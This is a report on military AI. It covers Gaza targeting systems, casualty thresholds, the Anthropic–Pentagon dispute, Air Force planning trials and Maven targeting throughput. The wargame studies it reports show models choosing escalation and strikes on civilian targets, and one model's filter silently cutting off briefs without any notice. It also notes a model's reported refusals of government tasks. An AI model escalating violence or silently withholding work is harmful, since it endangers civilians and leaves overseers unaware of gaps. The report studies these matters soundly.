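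Arab News reported 37,000 targets in *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. If one in ten names was wrong, the system marked about 3,700 people wrongly. In a population of 2.3 million, that is a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16%, so a classifier can look excellent by engineering standards and still mark thousands of the wrong people. The 90% accuracy figure would also apply only to the threshold in force when personnel drew the sample, so anyone who later lowered the threshold would have needed a new check.

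Other sources described looser rules on evidence. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people told the Washington Post that the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said at times the only check was that the target was male.

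Accounts of review time vary. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target (reproduced in Longreads, 2024), while the Washington Post's sources gave a range of three minutes to five hours. These figures may describe different stages of review, since checking that someone is male takes less time than vetting a new nomination. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews, if they happened, probably came from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue.

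The number of civilian deaths that the military would accept reportedly rose as well. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. According to Common Dreams, two of +972's sources said that early in the Gaza war the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative whom Lavender marked, and more than 100 for some senior ones.

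A ceiling that high matters far more than the error rate. Suppose 100 strikes on junior operatives each kill the target and 15 civilians. If 10% of the identifications are wrong, the strikes kill 90 combatants, 10 misidentified people and 1,500 others. A perfect classifier would prevent the ten mistaken strikes, saving 160 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 1,350 civilians. Any ceiling below 15 would rule out all 100 strikes as planned. A ceiling also depends on accurate estimates. If software predicts 12 deaths where 24 people are present, the strike passes a ceiling of 15. The AI Incident Database's copy of Abraham's investigation reports that automated software miscounted the non-combatants near targets.

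#### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a published reply to the Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the human-led process more accurate.

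Some of these statements are compatible with the journalists' accounts. Analysts can treat a database as if it decided who is a target, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests something close to this, that the military designed Lavender as a repository of intelligence and may have used it to validate targets. The military could also have directed officers to check every target, even if some didn't. The claim that no system predicts whether a person is a militant is harder to reconcile with the accounts, because several people independently told two news organisations about a score that did this.

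The IDF disputes the reported ceilings on civilian deaths, saying that commanders do not assess civilian harm "categorically" when they approve individual strikes. But commanders could still have estimated the harm from each strike and then compared the estimate with a number fixed for the target's rank. Records of strikes that commanders refused as excessive, even though the expected deaths were under the reported number, would be good evidence for the military's version.

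The Washington Post investigation, published almost nine months after Abraham's report on Lavender, describes faults in the software but puts more weight on what commanders accepted. Its sources described facial-recognition matches that appeared accurate, but also a failure to confirm that the people were still active militants. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Post that Israel appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties, and that this, together with the systems' speed and doubtful accuracy, raised the death toll. On this account, better software with the same settings would have prevented only some of the deaths.

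Both sides agree that Israel used software to help produce targets, that Gospel recommended some of them, and that the rules required a person to approve each one. The military announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets. The two sides disagree about whether the military treated Lavender's output as a decision, how much review that output received, and whether limits on civilian deaths based on the target's rank decided strikes. Lavender's threshold and the share of strikes that relied on it are not public, so nobody outside the military can calculate how many deaths a stricter threshold would have prevented.

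Even senior Israeli commanders may not have known enough to judge. Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to them did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that the people who prepared the reports knew. A commander reading such a report couldn't tell that a threshold had been used to produce a name, and so couldn't ask what it was.

### The American casualty cut-off

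The US military used to set a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A commander could approve strikes with expected civilian deaths up to that value and had to refer anything above it to a superior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians.

This rule determined who decided on a strike. If all the expected casualties on the sample target sheet in the ISMLLW presentation were deaths, then under a cut-off of 30 the attack with 250 would have gone to Washington for a decision and the one with 12 would have stayed with the local commander. Falling above or below the cut-off would not have made either strike lawful or unlawful, and the local commander would still have had to decide whether 12 deaths were excessive. In +972's account of Gaza, by contrast, the target's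 rank largely determined how many deaths were acceptable.

In practice the difference can shrink. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the cut-off in Iraq and that all were approved. Staff may also come to see any number below the line as acceptable. American doctrine has since dropped the cut-off value. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, objected to fixed numbers on legal grounds when commenting on the Gaza reports. She said that fifteen civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that nobody can set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume it will be lawful every time.

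### Values that come with the model

Companies that sell general-purpose language models to armed forces also make choices about values before any commander sees the product, through usage policies and training. A usage policy is a contract term that forbids certain uses, so the buyer can read it, negotiate over it or break it. Training changes how the model responds, for example by making it refuse some requests. An officer will notice a refusal, but will find it much harder to notice that a model ranks cautious plans slightly higher or lower than another company's model would. Training a model to carry out every lawful request is also a choice about values, because someone decided that the model should leave such judgements to the user.

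Anthropic, the American maker of the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) went to court in 2026 over who may set such limits. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government. In September 2025 the department asked for permission to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

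In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, drawing on the appeals court's opinion). In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

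The Pentagon argues that once it has acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how the military operates. This argument has some force because commanders answer to courts and elected leaders for what they do, while a company's executives do not, and a unit that has built its planning around a model could be in trouble if the model refuses a task during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list doesn't match the two remaining prohibitions in both Anthropic's petition and the summary of the court's opinion.

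Anthropic argues that the two uses are unsafe, that it stated its limits openly, and that the government punished it for saying so in public. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, largely agreed. Her order, quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, said that the department was free to choose another vendor but that its broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She found that the company had no back door into models deployed in national security systems and its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

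The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on a broader law, which covers manipulation by "any person", while the law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery. It also cited occasions on which the model had supposedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns a company's actions, not its motives, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says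 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin ruled on retaliation, fair procedure and the scope of one law, and the appeals court ruled on whether the department had acted lawfully under another law. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. But in its reasoning about training, the majority treated a vendor's choices as able to shape an operation from inside the software, and that reasoning would apply to any company's model.

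Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the meantime, Lin's injunction against the first designation stands, and the department may exclude Claude under the second. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

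Outsiders, and probably many officers, know little about what other vendors have agreed to. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

#### The "unbiased AI" clause

The Pentagon also began writing requirements about models' values into its contracts. In October 2026 it issued guidance that applies President Trump's order on "woke AI" to military purchases of language models. MeriTalk describes two principles: "truth-seeking", which means a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological positions. Vendors may have to supply documentation and a way for users to report suspect outputs. Officials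 may also ask about training and safeguards, depending on the use and its risks. A vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. Parts of the department may adapt the wording to the purchase.

The first principle would help with feasibility questions. In the bridge example, it supports an officer who demands that the software show how uncertain the estimated delay of 12 to 18 hours is. The second is harder to apply to value questions. Recommending against a strike because six deaths seem too many is a value judgment, and so is recommending the strike. The guidance gives the department a contractual basis for objecting to either recommendation, but 15 business days is much too slow for correcting one during an operation. The terms also apply primarily to language models, so they might not cover a scoring system like the one sources describe in Gaza, though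 government-wide policy asks agencies to consider similar terms for other models.

### Fixing limits in advance or leaving them to the case

Preset limits have advantages over case-by-case judgement. If ten officers review the same strike with six expected deaths, some will approve it and others will refuse, so whether the six people live may depend on who is on duty. A ceiling removes that difference. The software can also apply it at full speed, and a lawyer or an inquiry can read it afterwards. An officer whose friends died that morning, like the exhausted major in the bridge example, may make worse decisions than the rule would produce.

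But the person who chose the number may have been angry too, and a mistake in a central setting affects every case. A ceiling that is five deaths too high, applied to 200 strikes, could permit up to 1,000 additional deaths, whereas one officer's bad judgement affects only the strikes that officer handles. Central settings can also change quickly. If the Washington Post's sources are right, the Israeli military halved the human evidence it required for Lavender's predictions at the start of the war. Persuading hundreds of analysts to lower their personal standards would have taken longer, and some would probably have objected.

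An officer judging case by case can consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. He may learn that the family upstairs has not left, or that the target is driving his daughter to a clinic, and spare the target even though the strike would have been lawful. A ceiling cannot produce that decision because it only sets the most that is permitted. The same discretion also allows some officers to be harsher than their colleagues, and their decisions are harder to review because they followed no written standard.

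How much a headquarters should fix in advance depends partly on time. Rockets arrive within minutes, so a crew defending a base needs limits that are already set. A strike on a man in his home usually leaves hours for a decision, so speed is a poor reason to approve it by target category alone. For planned strikes, it is safer to fix prohibitions in advance and leave permission to a person. Forces can follow a no-strike list and refuse any target below a set confidence level, while an officer still has to justify each strike that passes both checks. If there is also a ceiling on expected deaths, strikes above it should go to a superior, as the American cut-off required on paper. The approving officer's screen should show each setting, who chose it and when it expires, so that somebody has to justify the setting again before the headquarters continues to use it.

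## Having a machine draft and compare plans

Once a headquarters has set its objectives and limits, it can use software to draft and compare courses of action. A person still chooses the plan, but the software determines which plans that person sees, in what order and with what figures beside them.

### From the commander's intent to a ranked list

Planning software usually works in four steps:

1. Staff encode the mission. They give the software the commander's intent, the available forces, the terrain, the enemy's likely moves and the limits.
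2. The software generates candidate plans.
3. It simulates each plan or scores it with a formula.
4. It ranks the plans and shows the user those at the top.

Unlike search programs, language models read orders and doctrine as text and write a plan. One research example is COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), commanders give it the mission as text or images, and it draws on doctrine supplied in its prompt and returns plans within seconds. A larger project is Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. It is meant to draft operational plans and orders and wargame them automatically, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, according to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

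A search program instead tries combinations of units, weapons, routes and times, discards those that break a constraint and scores the rest. The closest tested example is a 2025 US Air Force trial in which software matched weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That suggests a search through combinations, although the article does not name the algorithms.

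A search program's formula contains its weights, so an officer can ask what they are. A language model can take an instruction that would be hard to put into a formula, such as "don't turn the town against us", but it has no comparable list of weights, so somebody has to test it to learn how it trades one thing against another.

Systems may also divide the drafting among several tools. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a May 2026 Air Force experiment in which one tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action, and a third added the support they needed. If the target is an enemy radar and the first tool lists "destroy" but leaves out "jam", the other two will produce only plans to destroy it, however well they work.

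### The Air Force's DASH trials

The weapon-matching trial was one of the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week events in Las Vegas, developers build planning tools and military crews try them out. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The May 2026 experiment, called MASH, joined tools for several tasks. Officials and participants have given these results:

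| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend actions against a target | Not reported | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of people's plans viable, 97% of the best tool's |
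| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | Analysis continuing |

Six companies and one military software team took part in DASH 2 and produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice, people will look at the solutions the software ranks highest. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

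The Department of War says that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 90%, a list of 6,000 recommendations would still contain 600 invalid ones. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some machine plans weren't completely viable and that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). An officer needs more expertise to catch such an error than to reject an absurd plan.

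The most striking comparison comes from DASH 3, in which American, British and Canadian operators worked with seven development teams on problems such as planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans and 48% of people's plans overall to be "viable and tactically valid", according to the figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The published accounts don't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage.

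The comparison also favoured the software in other ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme's team, listed several in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narratives for its algorithm. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand. The results are good evidence that software can hold 20 pages of weapon data in memory better than a tired crew, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff on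 familiar ground. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The evidence from MASH is more limited. The figure of five or six taskings comes from one captain, who compared his team's work with its work a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends matched the previous trials and that the software could greatly increase the number of viable options.

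All of these measures concern feasibility. DASH 2 measured speed, quantity and quality, and DASH 3 also assessed whether each plan would work. The published results include no score for acceptability, doctrine's test of whether the gains are worth the costs. The DASH 3 tools did consider risk, along with fuel, time and routes, but a viable plan can still be unacceptable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude makes this distinction himself, saying that it takes a human to decide "this is the right thing to do".

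The July 2026 trial came closer to testing judgement. Its organisers changed the rules of engagement while crews were working, and Ohlund said the programme was moving towards problems where people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* still reports results about process, such as how the crews' work changed when they used the companies' tools. A future trial could ask a separate panel of commanders and lawyers which of the viable plans they would refuse to carry out.

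### Language models as staff officers

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mission analysis, the first step of planning. It gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another language model marked against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts.

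The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that depended on combining several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. The models did worst at working out what information the commander would need before deciding (31%) and at identifying where decisions would arise (38%).

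In one scenario, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while the president considers ordering regime change. A good brief warns that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. No document lists this as a task, so the planner has to recognise the problem. At least 60% of missed points were omissions like leaving out this warning, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. An officer can check a false statement against the documents, but will notice an omission only if they already know what should be there.

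The briefs also averaged about four mistakes of the kinds the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for coverage. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence without a refusal message, so a staff relying on it in those crises would not have been told why the analysis was incomplete.

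Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected no human-written briefs, so nobody knows how human planners would score. The marking is reasonably reliable. When a panel of four trained planners reached a majority on an item, the marking model's verdict matched theirs 78% of the time, though the planners often disagreed with one another. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software, but the results do little to promote the product, and the team released every brief and verdict for others to check.

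### How a list of options shapes the choice

Suppose a commander has to retake a port, and the software scores three plans. Each plan gains one point for each percentage point in its chance of success, loses one point for each expected death among the commander's troops, and loses w points for each expected civilian death.

| Plan | Chance of success | Own deaths | Civilian deaths | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
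|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heavy bombardment, then assault | 90% | 10 | 40 | **72** | 40 | 0 |
| B: limited artillery, then assault | 80% | 15 | 15 | 62 | **50** | 35 |
| C: assault without artillery | 70% | 20 | 5 | 49 | 45 | **40** |

Plan A ranks first if w is below 0.6, plan B if w is between 0.6 and 1.5, and plan C if w is above 1.5. Raising w from 0.2 to 2 reverses the whole ranking without changing any estimate in the table. At w = 1, the formula counts a civilian's death the same as a soldier's, and at 0.2 it counts five civilian deaths as one soldier's. As in the artillery example, a commander who sees only the scores can't tell that the ranking depends on how much weight civilian deaths get relative to soldiers' deaths.

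Showing the weights wouldn't help with plans the software never displays. If it discards every plan with less than a 75% chance of success before scoring, plan C disappears, and a commander who would have accepted a greater risk of failure to save ten more civilians can't choose it. The software might also generate 300 plans and show only the top three, all versions of plan A that differ only in which road the tanks take, leaving the commander no alternative to the bombardment.

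The top-ranked plan can also become an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. A machine's plan is relevant to the decision, so people have better reason to stay close to it and may find it harder to notice when they have adjusted too little.

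First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her team a solid starting point. Starting from such a plan is a sensible way to save time if the missing 20% is a tanker or a better route. But if the plan has the wrong purpose, or involves deaths the commander would not accept, improving its details won't fix it. The DASH trials compared the speed and quality of crews with and without software. To measure anchoring, the organisers would also have to compare which plans the two groups preferred.

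### What the models tend to choose

When a language model drafts the plans, its tendencies affect which ones it proposes, and researchers have tried to measure those tendencies by having models play out crises. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war between six invented countries, with one model controlling all six in each run. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

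| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any strike on a civilian target | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

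The last two rows cover only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three past attacks, so these figures are useful for comparing models but don't predict casualties.

Each run allows at most 252 actions, with six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns. A program choosing at random would hit about 42 civilian targets per run, so even Llama chose them clearly less often than chance. But a model that proposes such a strike once in 70 actions will propose several in a long campaign, and somebody has to catch each one. The rise in expected deaths also suggests that a single-question test would miss part of the problem, since a headquarters that keeps asking for the next move may get harsher suggestions as the conflict goes on.

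The design probably encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. The models also played national leaders, which is a different task from drafting options for a commander. No humans played the same game for comparison, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better. But the three models faced identical situations, so the differences between them are more informative than the absolute rates. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning is in effect choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

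In an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

Researchers tested newer models in two studies published in 2026. In one, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. A planning model with the same inclination could list five ways to continue an operation and none to end it.

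Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. They varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the situation, and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing no escalation (58% of its answers), but also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%). Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This may reflect a real difference in strategic position, but the benchmark can't show whether it does because the questions have no correct answers.

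The most useful finding for a planning staff is probably how often the models gave inconsistent answers. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asks once may get a recommendation that the same model would change if asked again.

These studies show that models released within months of one another still differ a good deal, so a headquarters should repeat its tests whenever a supplier replaces the model. They don't show whether newer models are safer or more dangerous than the ones Drinkall tested, because they used different scenarios and lists of actions. Comparing them would require running the current models through the air war Drinkall used.

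### Getting a more useful list

A staff can ask for plans that differ in what they sacrifice. For the port, it could request the plan most likely to succeed, the plan with the fewest civilian deaths that still has at least a 70% chance of success, and one in between. Software can also remove every plan that another plan beats on all measures and show what remains. Here all three would remain, because none beats another on every measure. The screen should also list the types of plan that the software discarded and the limit each one broke, so that the commander can ask whether that limit should hold in this case.

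If the software uses a formula, the commander should see its weights and the points at which the ranking changes. A commander can accept or reject a sentence like "Plan A leads only if a civilian's death counts for less than 0.6 of a soldier's" without knowing any mathematics. A language model can't supply such a number reliably, so the staff should put the separate estimates in a table and leave out any overall score. They should also run the same request several times and tell the commander if the recommended plan keeps changing.

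Somebody on the staff should write one option before anyone opens the machine's list. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to do this and fewer than half of their plans were viable, so the human draft may well be worse than the machine's. It is still useful because it records what the staff thought the operation was for before they saw the list, and it may include something the software left out. Staff planning an operation a day ahead can easily spare 19 minutes, though a crew under rocket fire can't. The Air Force could test the benefit in a future DASH trial by having half of the crews draft a plan first, giving the other half the machine's list immediately, and comparing which plans they choose.

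## Recommending targets faster than people can examine them

Targeting software can send a headquarters hundreds of recommendations a day, and somebody has to approve or reject each one, whereas planning software gives a commander a few courses of action to compare. The American Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of targeting software, and its published figures can be used to estimate roughly how long a person has to examine each target.

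### From a sensor to a strike

Much of the public knowledge about Maven comes from Palantir's demonstrations and from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, draws on both. A recommendation typically goes through six steps:

1. The system collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources.
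2. Computer-vision models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can confirm or correct the label.
3. The software puts detections from different sensors on one map, together with friendly forces and the civilian population.
4. A user selects a detection and nominates it as a target.
5. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
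6. Someone with the authority to do so approves the strike. The user sends the order from the same screen and watches the result.

The yellow box is evidence only of what kind of object is in the picture. Before nominating the object as a target, somebody also needs a reason to think it belongs to the enemy and is worth attacking. Time, distance and fuel only help determine whether a strike is feasible.

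A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows why an attack needs more justification than a correct detection. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile, and a more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented it.

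Language models were added to the system later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. The system first used Anthropic's Claude for this. According to a 2026 DefenseScoop headline, the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, so the speeds users reported with Claude may not apply to its replacement.

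### From drone video to budgets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because it had more drone video than people to watch it. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

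In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, early versions of the detection models were less than 30% accurate, and at times less than 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The military nevertheless introduced them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Ukraine received a basic version in 2022, with mixed results, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

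The Maven Smart System, the map and workflow that users see, grew out of this project. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Stanley put the number above 50,000 a year later. He wants to extend such tools to more than three million people across the department. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him telling a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026. The Pentagon was also adding logistics, supply and budget data. Using one system saves a lot of copying, but it also means that an error in the shared map can reach intelligence officers, planners and logisticians at once.

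Bloomberg (2026) reported that the March 2026 memorandum that made Maven a program of record also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for the system's performance. By then, American forces were already using Maven in the war against Iran.

### Capacity, nominations and strikes

Claims about Maven's speed often mix three quantities: the number of targets a staff and its software could process (capacity), the number someone puts forward for approval (nominations), and the number of attacks forces carry out (strikes).

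According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This claim is about capacity, and it compares an exercise, where mistakes killed nobody, with a war.

Military leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, according to Baptist News Global.

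An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS describes striking 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Another fivefold gain would bring the total to 5,000 a day, the figure people sometimes give for Maven with language models. That figure is based on one anonymous estimate of speed, and American forces have struck far fewer targets per day.

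CENTCOM reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. That is roughly 300 a day after the first day. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets before the war, so the first day's total doesn't mean that anyone examined 1,000 new nominations in 24 hours.

In his statement to Congress, Stanley also says that Maven and a companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later he says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region fell from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true if the seconds refer to a single step, such as finding an aircraft within range, and the hours to the whole process.

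None of these figures shows how many nominations people rejected. Reviewers turned down about 5% if the 1,000 strikes came from 1,050 nominations, but 80% if they came from 5,000. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is very good or that nobody is really checking, and outsiders can't begin to investigate which without knowing the rate.

### What fits into 72 seconds

The average time available for each recommendation is the number of reviewers multiplied by 3,600 seconds and divided by the number of recommendations an hour. With 20 reviewers and the hoped-for rate of 1,000 an hour, that is 20 × 3,600 / 1,000, or 72 seconds. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

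| Situation | Time for each item |
|---|---|
| 1,000 items an hour, all 20 people reviewing | 72 seconds |
| The same, but half the staff are busy with other work | 36 seconds |
| The same, with all 20 reviewing and two people checking every item | 36 seconds per check |
| The same, after a filter has removed 80% of the items | 6 minutes |
| 5,000 items a day, 20 people reviewing around the clock | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
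| 1,000 items a day, 20 people reviewing around the clock | 28 minutes 48 seconds |

At the pace of the first day in Iran, 20 reviewers could have spent almost half an hour on each target, though keeping 20 on duty around the clock takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed those targets. The figure of 72 seconds would apply if the armed forces reached their goal with a staff the size of the one in the exercises.

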